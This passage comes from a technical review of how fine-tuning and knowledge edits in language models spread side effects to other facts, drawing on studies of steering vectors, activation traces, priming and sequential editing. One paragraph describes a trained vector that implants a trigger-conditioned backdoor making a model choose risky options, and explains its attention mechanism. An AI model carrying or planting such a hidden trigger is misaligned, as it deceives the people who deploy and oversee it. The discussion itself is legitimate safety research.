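The risk task gives the best evidence that the vector has a meaning. The ten closest matches between the vector for safe behaviour and the model's output vectors for words included "cautious", "lowering" and several words for "reduce" in other languages. The closest matches for the Tokyo vector, from the locations task, had no clear connection with the city and included the word "engender" and the fragment "teger".

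Some of the results fit the constant-vector account less well. In the locations and functions tasks, Wang and colleagues added the trained vector only at the codename. This resembles adding a value change at "Eiffel Tower" and doesn't test what the same vector would do to other subjects. Adapters on all layers, which are closer to ordinary fine-tuning, almost completely failed the test questions in these two tasks. The evidence for the account therefore comes mainly from adapters in a single, well-chosen layer.

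The trained vectors also differed from the obvious semantic step, which is the average activation for a function's real name, such as "divide_by_four", minus the activation for its codename. This step worked in early layers, but the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity to it. Vectors trained with different random seeds also differed from one another. Like ROME's value change, a trained vector may include components that affect only untrained answers. Two fine-tunes that teach the same fact could therefore have different side effects, which the semantic step alone would not predict.

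On the backdoor task, both the vector and the adapter failed the test and scored below the original model. But a single vector, always added at the last token, taught the model to choose the risky option only when the trigger was present, with nearly perfect accuracy on new examples like those in training. Preliminary evidence suggests that this vector works by changing which earlier tokens the last token attends to. Restoring the original attention queries stopped the backdoor from working. A constant shift in activations can therefore change one answer and leave another unchanged, depending on what else is in the prompt.

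### Traces in unrelated text

If fine-tuning adds much the same vector to a model's hidden states on every text, the vector should be detectable in text unrelated to the training topic. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for it in 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty of the models had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, six to play a word-guessing game, and one to prefer cats. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 ordinary texts. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer hidden states across the texts.

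To interpret an average difference, the researchers inserted it into the model's processing of a neutral prompt and recorded which words became likely. Depending on the model, 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 words were related to the training topic. For a model trained on false baking facts, these words included "Culinary" and "masterful". When the researchers added a larger multiple of the difference while this model answered a request for a joke, it wrote about a cake-baking method instead. They also gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could send the models five further prompts. The agent identified the general aim of the training for 91 per cent of the models. An agent without the results did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts.

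An average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations always exists, so Minder and colleagues tested whether it affects what the model predicts. In three fine-tuned models, they replaced the part of the hidden state along this direction with the original model's. All three became worse at predicting their training documents. Qwen3 1.7B and a Llama 3.2 model also became better at predicting ordinary text, so this direction had caused some of the damage fine-tuning did to those predictions. As a control, they made the same replacement along differences between random pairs of the original model's activations. This had almost no effect in the Qwen and Llama models, but it did harm in Gemma 3 1B, which makes Gemma's result on ordinary text hard to interpret.

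These directions look more like topics than like steps from an old object to a new one. After an edit from France to Egypt, a topic vector would make many continuations more Egyptian, but it wouldn't specifically turn Paris into Cairo. Pope and colleagues observed a similarly general drift, towards Albania and the Soviet Union, after ten ROME edits. Minder and colleagues didn't compare their vectors with the step between two objects, so their results don't test the parallelogram.

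The training sets were also very different from a single-fact edit. In the experiments where Minder and colleagues varied the training mix, they trained a model on 40,000 documents about one topic, with several related false claims. They attribute the traces to the similarity of the documents. If every document is about baking, a model can reduce its training error by representing "baking" all the time. A typical edit uses only one sentence or a few paraphrases. The shorter training should leave a weaker trace, but the examples are even more alike, which could make it stronger.

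Adding one ordinary web text for every ten training documents weakened the traces considerably. With two web texts per document, the effect of adding the vector was close to baseline in all three models tested. Training on fewer documents also weakened the traces, but the models learned the false facts less firmly. Broad training on chat data left little or no trace. Mixing unrelated examples into the training data may therefore avoid most of the constant shift, although these results are little evidence about damage to particular facts.

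### Surprising words

Some predictors of side effects use no geometry. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied how training on a single new text affects a model's answers to other prompts. They used a language model to generate most of their 1,320 short texts, which range from plain facts to nonsense. Each text contains one of twelve keywords, all colours, places, jobs or foods. They trained a model on each text separately, including the text in 20 to 40 consecutive batches of eight examples.

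After being trained on one text claiming that people associate joy with the colour vermilion, the model also gave vermilion as a possible colour for sand, polluted water and human skin. The researchers call this priming and measure it as the factor by which the probability of the keyword, here "vermilion", rises, averaged over prompts on the same theme. Priming is a form of copying in which the affected questions share little with the new text except the type of answer.

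The researchers compared priming with eight properties of the texts, such as length, readability and the model's overall loss. The most reliable predictor was the probability the model assigned to the keyword in its original context before training, though they plot the correlations without stating the values. When this probability was below about one in a thousand, training usually caused priming, and above that it caused very little. The pattern appeared in PaLM 2, Llama 7B and Gemma 2B. It also held among the 110 texts that share a keyword and were tested on the same prompts, so it doesn't simply reflect how rare the word is.

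To test whether a keyword's low probability causes the priming, Sun and colleagues took the 48 texts that primed most and had a language model rewrite them so that related words lead up to the keyword. One rewrite describes a ripe banana as "a bright red-orange color" before it uses "vermilion". The rewrites made the keyword much less surprising and reduced priming by a median of 75 per cent in PaLM 2 and 50 per cent in the other two models, which still learned the original texts. Plain rewording helped less. The result supports the idea that surprise causes priming, but the rewrites were also longer and gave the models other words to learn, so the keyword's probability wasn't the only thing that changed.

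A surprising word may cause more priming because training has to raise its probability further. Raising a probability from 0.00001 to nearly 1 increases its natural logarithm by 11.5, while starting from 0.1 increases it by only 2.3. If this were the whole explanation, texts whose keywords gained more log-probability during training should also cause more priming. Sun and colleagues found this pattern in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma, and they regard the mechanism as unknown. They also found that discarding the largest 8 per cent of the weight changes cut priming by a median of 96 per cent in PaLM 2, about 70 per cent in Gemma and about 50 per cent in Llama, while the models still remembered the text. Learning a text and priming therefore don't depend on exactly the same weight changes.

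The keyword's probability is a rival explanation for the size of side effects, but not for which facts change. It gives one number per text, so it can't predict whether an edit will disturb the colour of sand more than the colour of skin. Closeness also matters in some form, because priming was much weaker when the prompts were about another theme, such as jobs instead of colours. Knowledge edits usually insert improbable objects, so their probabilities may vary less and be less useful for prediction. When the researchers trained on 100 CounterFact statements, the amount of priming varied less than in their own collection. A study of activation similarity should compare edits whose new objects were equally improbable, to rule out surprise as an explanation.

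### Popular answers

Popularity is another predictor that needs no access to activations. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a graph of 432,562 facts checked against Wikidata, a public database. They call a fact popular if many other facts in the graph have the same object. For example, the fact that a city is in the United States would count as popular because many facts have the United States as their object. This measure differs from the subject's degree, which predicted the damage in Takahashi and colleagues' synthetic graphs.

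Four models, with 2 to 31 billion parameters, were fine-tuned on false facts, such as Lyon being the capital of France. The LoRA adapters changed only the attention query and value matrices, not the MLPs that ROME edits. For each false fact, the training set had 150 questions about it, 400 about distant true facts and 100 on other subjects.

The researchers looked for damage by testing facts sampled from a graph, rather than a preset list of related questions. Two facts are neighbours in the graph if they share an entity, and for each update the researchers sampled up to 30 facts at each distance from one to five steps. They kept the facts that the model had answered correctly before the update and counted how many it now got wrong. Across about 139,000 pairs of an updated and a tested fact, 36 per cent of the answers changed from right to wrong. The rate ranged from 21 per cent in Gemma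 4 31B to 52 per cent in Qwen3.5 9B.

With rates this high, the false fact may not have caused the damage. In another experiment with Qwen3.5 9B, 94 per cent of the facts one step away flipped, and so did 75 per cent of those five steps away. The average was 80 per cent, far above the 52 per cent for the same model, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference. Because the damage declines so slowly with distance, it could come from the training in general. The test also requires an exact match with an accepted answer, so a change in how the model phrases its answers may count as an error. Zhang and colleagues set aside 50 unrelated questions to detect a general decline but give no scores for them. Training on the 500 true and unrelated examples alone would be a better control.

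A constant topic vector probably doesn't explain most of these errors. There were more than three unrelated examples for every example about the false fact, and Minder and colleagues found that the readable traces had almost disappeared at a lower ratio. This comparison is only suggestive because the models and training data differ.

Facts with popular objects flipped more often than facts with rare objects in all four models, whether the updated fact was popular or rare. Zhang and colleagues show the size of this difference only in charts. They also conclude that updates to popular facts do more damage to other facts, but the evidence for this is mixed. In the experiment with the 80 per cent average, 80.5 per cent of the tested facts flipped after updates to popular facts and 85.1 per cent after updates to rare ones, with ten updates in each group.

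They then tried to reduce the damage by penalising changes in the model's predictions on 100 other facts during training. This lowered the average flip rate from 79.8 per cent to 68.0 when the protected facts were popular, 71.6 when they were rare and 74.7 when they were random. Popularity doesn't fully explain these results, because protecting rare facts worked better than protecting random ones. On two public benchmarks, protecting popular facts also worked better than protecting facts whose questions were similar in meaning to the updates. That comparison shows which facts are more useful to protect, but not which ones an update damages.

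Zhang and colleagues conclude that surface similarity doesn't explain most of the errors, but they tested only the spelling of the entities' names. Across all pairs, the correlation between similar spelling and flipping was 0.05. Pairs with nearly identical names flipped 64 per cent of the time, but they made up less than 1 per cent of the total. Among facts at the same distance from the same update, the average correlation was practically zero. This last comparison didn't control for popularity or measure activations, so we can't tell from it whether CLaRE or the spillover coefficient would still predict damage among equally popular facts.

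The effect of popularity may itself be partly geometric. All facts with the object "United States" share the same output words, so an update that lowers the score of those words could damage them all at once. Alternatively, the model may have learned some of these facts only weakly. A model that defaults to "United States" when it has only weakly learned the correct country will often be right, but a small disturbance can change its answer. Comparing popular and rare facts with the same initial margin would show how much of the effect comes from weak learning. If popular facts still flipped more often, comparing facts with the same object could show whether activation similarity helps predict flips beyond what popularity predicts.

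## When edits damage the geometry itself

Similarity-based forecasts such as CLaRE use activations from the unedited model, so they depend on the edit leaving the layout of those activations mostly intact. A single ROME edit can't change a prompt's keys at the edited layer, because earlier parts of the network produce them, but it can change all the activations computed after them. If it rearranges those later activations as a whole, distances measured before the edit no longer describe the edited model.

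### A ring of entities

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, built a small model in which they could observe such a rearrangement. They arranged 2,048 entities in a circle, in three different random orders. In each order, eight relations link each entity to its neighbours one to four places away on either side. They trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through these facts, but included the facts about some pairs of neighbours in only one direction. The model recalled 94 to 99 per cent of the facts, inferred the missing reverse facts about as well, and combined two relations correctly in 79 to 94 per cent of cases.

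To see the layout, they recorded the hidden state after the second attention layer for every entity, with the relation held fixed. They projected these states into three dimensions with Isomap, a method that tries to preserve distances along a curved surface. By the end of training, the points formed a ring in the same order as the entities.

They then used ROME to replace a correct neighbour with an entity one to four places away from it, with 25 edits at each distance. To measure the distortion, they compared D, the matrix of distances between all pairs of entities before the edit, with D*, the same matrix afterwards:

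R = ‖D* − D‖ / ‖D‖

The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Nishi and colleagues call the breakdown of the layout "representation shattering". The table shows the average distortion and the percentage-point loss of accuracy on facts from a circular order that neither the edit nor the editing method used.

| Places between old and new answer | ROME: R | ROME: loss | MEMIT: R | MEMIT: loss | PMET: R | PMET: loss |
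|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.84 | 1.8 | 1.85 | 1.2 | 1.83 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 21.89 | 67.0 | 7.49 | 51.9 | 6.14 | 43.4 |
| 3 | 26.52 | 76.1 | 8.35 | 64.0 | 5.75 | 44.3 |
| 4 | 28.68 | 77.9 | 7.70 | 70.3 | 6.31 | 52.7 |

Moving an answer by one place did little harm, while moving it by two ruined about half of the model's knowledge or more. Nishi and colleagues conclude that distortion grows with distance for every editor. For MEMIT and PMET, however, that conclusion depends on the jump in R between one place and two, since R doesn't rise consistently after that. The same R can also accompany different amounts of damage under different editors. MEMIT's four-place edits reduced accuracy slightly more than ROME's two-place edits did, with about a third of the distortion.

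The link was much stronger among models edited with ROME. When the researchers used ROME to correct facts the model had learned wrongly, accuracy fell by about 22 points on average, and R explained 90.5 per cent of the variation in that drop across the edited models.

R also combines changes in the layout's shape with changes in its size. If an edit doubled every distance, R would be 1 even though the ring was still perfect. If the published values follow the formula as written, an R of 28.68 means that the distances grew about 29-fold overall, because distances can't be negative. The projections show the ring breaking up, but R alone can't distinguish this from expansion.

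Distance could also cause distortion and errors separately. A more distant answer may need a longer value change, and the side effects at the edited layer grow in proportion to that length. Nishi and colleagues consider the effect of distance compelling evidence, but not proof, that shattering causes the errors. Comparing near and distant edits with value changes of equal length would test this better.

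The damage is far more widespread than in the toy models of Takahashi and colleagues, where almost all facts about other subjects survived. One likely reason is that the ring model represents 2,048 entities with hidden states of only 24 dimensions, so the entities' keys probably overlap heavily.

### Months, cities and larger models

The evidence from pretrained models is much weaker. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to change month arithmetic in Llama 3 8B Instruct, for example making August the answer to "eight months after January". They made 36 such edits with answers one month too early, then repeated the experiment with answers two and three months too early. As the answers moved further from the correct month, the ring formed by the twelve months became more distorted, and accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, gradually declined. The ring also became more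 distorted in Mamba 2.8B, which has a different architecture, but they couldn't run the exam because this model isn't trained to follow instructions.

These experiments compare only three distances. Because the edits are about the order of the months, some change in the ring may be part of learning the new answers rather than a side effect. The lower exam scores are a clearer side effect, but they come from one model after 36 edits.

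In a third experiment, the researchers used single ROME edits to reassign each of 25 European cities to another country in GPT-2 XL, choosing the closest or the most distant of the available countries in the model's layout. On average, R was only 1.15 times as high for the most distant country as for the closest, whereas in the ring model it was about 16 times as high for moves of four places as for moves of one. They report no accuracy scores for the GPT-2 XL edits. In the two of these edits they plotted, the points moved inwards, whereas the high R values in the ring model imply that distances grew.

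If the effect of distance holds in large models, it could improve forecasts. The distance between the old and new objects might help predict whether an edit that places Paris in Spain does less damage than one that places it in the United Kingdom, which the spillover coefficient can't predict.

### Weights and activations after many edits

A model in use may need thousands of edits. In *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025) made 2,000 successive edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with ROME, MEMIT, MEND and PMET. The norm of the edited matrices rose throughout, while the other matrices did not change, and scores on standard language tests fell. Ordinary fine-tuning also increased the norms in Llama 2 7B, but Gupta and colleagues think fine-tuning does less harm because all the matrices grow together.

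A growing norm doesn't show that the edits push in a common direction. If a change Δ is unrelated to the existing weights W, then

‖W + Δ‖² ≈ ‖W‖² + ‖Δ‖²

so random changes would make the norm grow too. The growth rate is more informative. The combined length of T unrelated changes of equal size grows with √T, and that of T changes in the same direction grows with T.

Gupta and colleagues also ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through GPT-2 XL before and after the ROME edits to layer 17. The hidden states stayed the same length up to that layer but were shorter in later layers. After 2,000 edits, the states at layer 40 were about half as long as in the original model.

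The states also moved to different regions of the space. Gupta and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the unedited model to tell which of two layers a state came from, and most were almost always right. On the edited model, the same classifiers were less accurate immediately after the edited layer, because some states now lay in the region the classifier assigned to another layer.

This drift affects some forecasts more than others. The spillover coefficients remain valid even after 2,000 edits, as long as ROME edits a single matrix. CLaRE uses activations from layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, which comes after the edited layer, so its scores would need to be recomputed.

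With editors that change several layers, the keys drift as well. *FisherEdit* (2026), which proposes an editing method, measured how far the hidden states of neighbourhood prompts moved during successive edits to Olmo 3 7B. The states moved clearly less with FisherEdit than with AlphaEdit at the first edited layer, but the advantage was smaller at the last one. *FisherEdit* attributes this to earlier edits having already altered the later layer's input.

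### Noise or a common direction

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing*, call the row of a rank-one update (how strongly each input triggers it) the activation vector, b, and the column (what it adds to the output) the influence vector, a. After many edits, the value for a key k has changed by the sum of cᵢaᵢ, where cᵢ = bᵢ · k. The squared length of this change is

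‖Σ cᵢaᵢ‖² = Σ cᵢ²‖aᵢ‖² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ cᵢcⱼ(aᵢ · aⱼ)

The last sum determines whether the edits behave like noise. If their contributions are unrelated, the terms of this sum roughly cancel and the total change grows with √T. Suppose 1,000 edits each move the Louvre's value by 0.01. The total shift is about 0.32 if the directions are unrelated and 10 if they are all the same. Even a small common component soon dominates, since an average cosine of only 0.05 between the contributions produces a shift of 2.3.

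Cao and colleagues define superimposed noise as the squared length of the total change at an edited fact's key, minus the squared length of that fact's own contribution. It measures how other edits interfere with an edited fact, although the formula for the total change also applies to a bystander. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B, the success of past edits fell as this noise rose, and fell sharply once the noise passed a certain level. We would expect a sudden drop if an answer changes only when the shift exceeds the answer's margin.

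The editor DeltaEdit uses AlphaEdit's activation vectors but keeps new influence vectors nearly orthogonal to earlier ones whenever interference becomes unusually high. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, the new answer ranked first for 93.9 per cent of the edited facts, compared with 77.1 per cent under AlphaEdit. On the stricter specificity test, which is based on the top answer, the score rose from 17.6 to 34.2 per cent. Such large gains suggest that the influence vectors had overlapped under AlphaEdit, because otherwise the constraint would have had little to remove. On GPT-2 XL, however, specificity hardly changed.

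DeltaEdit gained little on zsRE, and Cao and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's less similar objects. If they are right, edits with similar new objects write similar vectors, and the sum of those vectors keeps a direction related to meaning. They didn't examine what that direction represents or whether bystanders' answers move along it, so we don't know whether objects such as Tirana and Tajikistan caused the drift that Pope and colleagues observed.

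Editors that keep working over longer sequences of edits give indirect evidence that the edits share a common component. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied three editors that normalise the gradient at the edited layer's output by subtracting its running average over all edits so far and dividing by its running standard deviation. Without this step, the editors failed on sequences of 2,000 to 20,000 edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct. Subtracting the average removes what the edits have in common, but dividing by the standard deviation controls their size. The study removed both operations together, so it doesn't show which matters more.

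Damage need not accumulate over a sequence of edits. Ma and colleagues prove that the normalised updates stay bounded and become nearly orthogonal, provided that all the edits come from the same distribution and the gradients' statistics stabilise. In their experiments, the second half of a sequence went better after the first half than without it.

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* considers the opposite extreme, a worst case in which every edit pushes the same way along a weak direction, and shows that distortion along that direction grows in proportion to the number of edits. The calculation treats the weak directions as fixed, but the paper's measurements show that they change quickly during editing, so the result applies only to short sequences of edits. The paper's measure of distortion correlated with the specificity score at −0.91 for ROME and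 −0.73 for MEMIT, but at 0.03 for AlphaEdit. The two strong correlations may arise partly because distortion and errors both increase as edits accumulate.

The harm a change does also depends on which input directions it acts on. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one parts ordered by strength. They added random changes of equal norm to Llama 3, each acting on a different group of input directions. Changes acting on the strongest directions sharply reduced scores on language tests, while those acting on the weakest had almost no effect.

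During 2,000 MEMIT edits, the strongest directions rotated until they were almost at right angles to the original ones, and test scores collapsed in the second half of the sequence. When Zhang and colleagues removed the parts of each update that acted on the original strong directions, MEMIT still inserted 83 per cent of zsRE facts in a run of 10,000 edits. Real edits therefore do much of their damage through a limited set of directions. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) cites Youssef and colleagues' related finding that removing the strongest directions of an edited matrix undid the edits and brought the model's output closer to the original. This concentration is evidence against evenly spread noise, but the strong directions need not correspond to particular meanings.

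### A comparison with random damage

*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) compared 1,000 edits with random changes to the weights. The study tested whether Qwen2.5 7B Instruct answers from memory or from a document in the prompt. Anand selected 174 facts that the model had firmly memorized and whose subjects appeared in none of the edits, then added passages that supported or contradicted the remembered answer. The margin of the model's choice is the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities.

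A model can use such margins for selective prediction, which means answering only when it is confident. Anand ranked the choices by the size of their margin, let the model answer a growing share of the questions, and plotted the error rate at each share. The area under this curve is the average error over all shares. It changes only if an edit makes confidence a worse guide to which choices are right, not if the edit shrinks every margin by the same factor.

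| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Score on MMLU, a general exam | Perplexity | Rise in selective-prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 62.75% | 9.8 | 0 |
| Random change, matched in size | 62.50% | 9.9 | 0.005 |
| Random change, strongest of five levels | 37.25% | 26.0 | 0.088 |
| 1,000 edits, cautious LoRA | 62.75% | 29.0 | 0.107 |
| 1,000 edits, MEMIT | 60.50% | 11.5 | 0.102 |

For the matched control, Anand generated random low-rank matrices for the same layers and scaled each to the norm of the real update in that layer. This keeps the location and size of the change but replaces its direction. The LoRA edits increased the error about 20 times as much as the control did, with almost the same exam score. Among the most confident quarter of choices, the error rose from 21.7 to 34.2 per cent.

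The factor of 20 depends on what counts as equal damage. The LoRA edits left the exam score unchanged but tripled perplexity, while the matched control hardly changed it. The strongest random change raised perplexity almost as much as the LoRA edits did, and increased error about four fifths as much. The exam result is also less precise than its four digits suggest. All the reported scores are multiples of 0.25 per cent, which is consistent with a test of 400 questions. A test of that size would have a standard error of about 2.4 points.

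The MEMIT result is more convincing because perplexity rose only slightly. Anand compared it with a random change that did somewhat more damage by both measures, giving an exam score of 56.5 per cent and a perplexity of 12.4. When the passage contained an outdated claim, MEMIT reduced the spread of the margins to 62 per cent of its original value. The random change left the spread 37 percentage points higher than MEMIT did (95 per cent confidence interval 28 to 45). The typical margin shifted about as much under the random change (1.25) as under MEMIT (1.69).

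Edit damage therefore has a structure that random damage of similar severity lacks, but that structure need not reflect meaning. Editing methods build their updates from the keys or gradients of real text, whereas a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions barely overlaps with real inputs. A random matrix of the same norm will therefore usually change the activations less, and the experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that direction matters even at equal norm. A stricter control would keep the edits' activation vectors and randomise only their influence vectors. If that did as much harm, the damage would depend on which inputs trigger the edits and not on what the edits add to the activations.

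Another of Anand's controls comes closer to testing for meaning. It trains each edit towards the new object of a different edit, which keeps the procedure and the set of objects the same but changes which object goes with which subject. After 100 edits with a more aggressive LoRA setting, this control reproduced the whole loss of spread, so the loss didn't depend on the pairing. Anand therefore treats the result for that setting as an effect of fine-tuning. At 1,000 edits, the control damaged the model too badly to be useful, so the question remains open for the main results.

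MEMIT changed five layers, and Anand applied each layer's saved update separately to a fresh model. The separate reductions in spread added up to about 3 per cent, but all five updates together reduced it by 38 per cent. A first-order forecast that adds up the layers' separate contributions would miss most of this effect.

The order of the edits can matter as much as their content. When AlphaEdit applied the same 1,000 edits to Qwen in three different orders, the model's exam scores were 27.5, 24.5 and 51.75 per cent, where guessing would give 25, and its perplexities were 31, 1,766 and 15, respectively. On Mistral 7B, the LoRA edits increased selective-prediction error by between 0.047 and 0.149, depending on the order. Forecasting the damage from a long sequence therefore requires knowing the edits' order and updating the forecast as the model changes.

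Predicting which facts would fail was harder still. Anand also tested the edited models with retrieved documents, some of them misleading, and accuracy fell from 59 per cent to 47 per cent after the LoRA edits and 45 per cent after MEMIT. Given one fact that failed and one that didn't, the margins measured after editing identified the failure 70 per cent of the time for the LoRA model, where chance would give 50. For MEMIT the figure was 51 per cent, and the unedited model's confidence did better, at 60 per cent.
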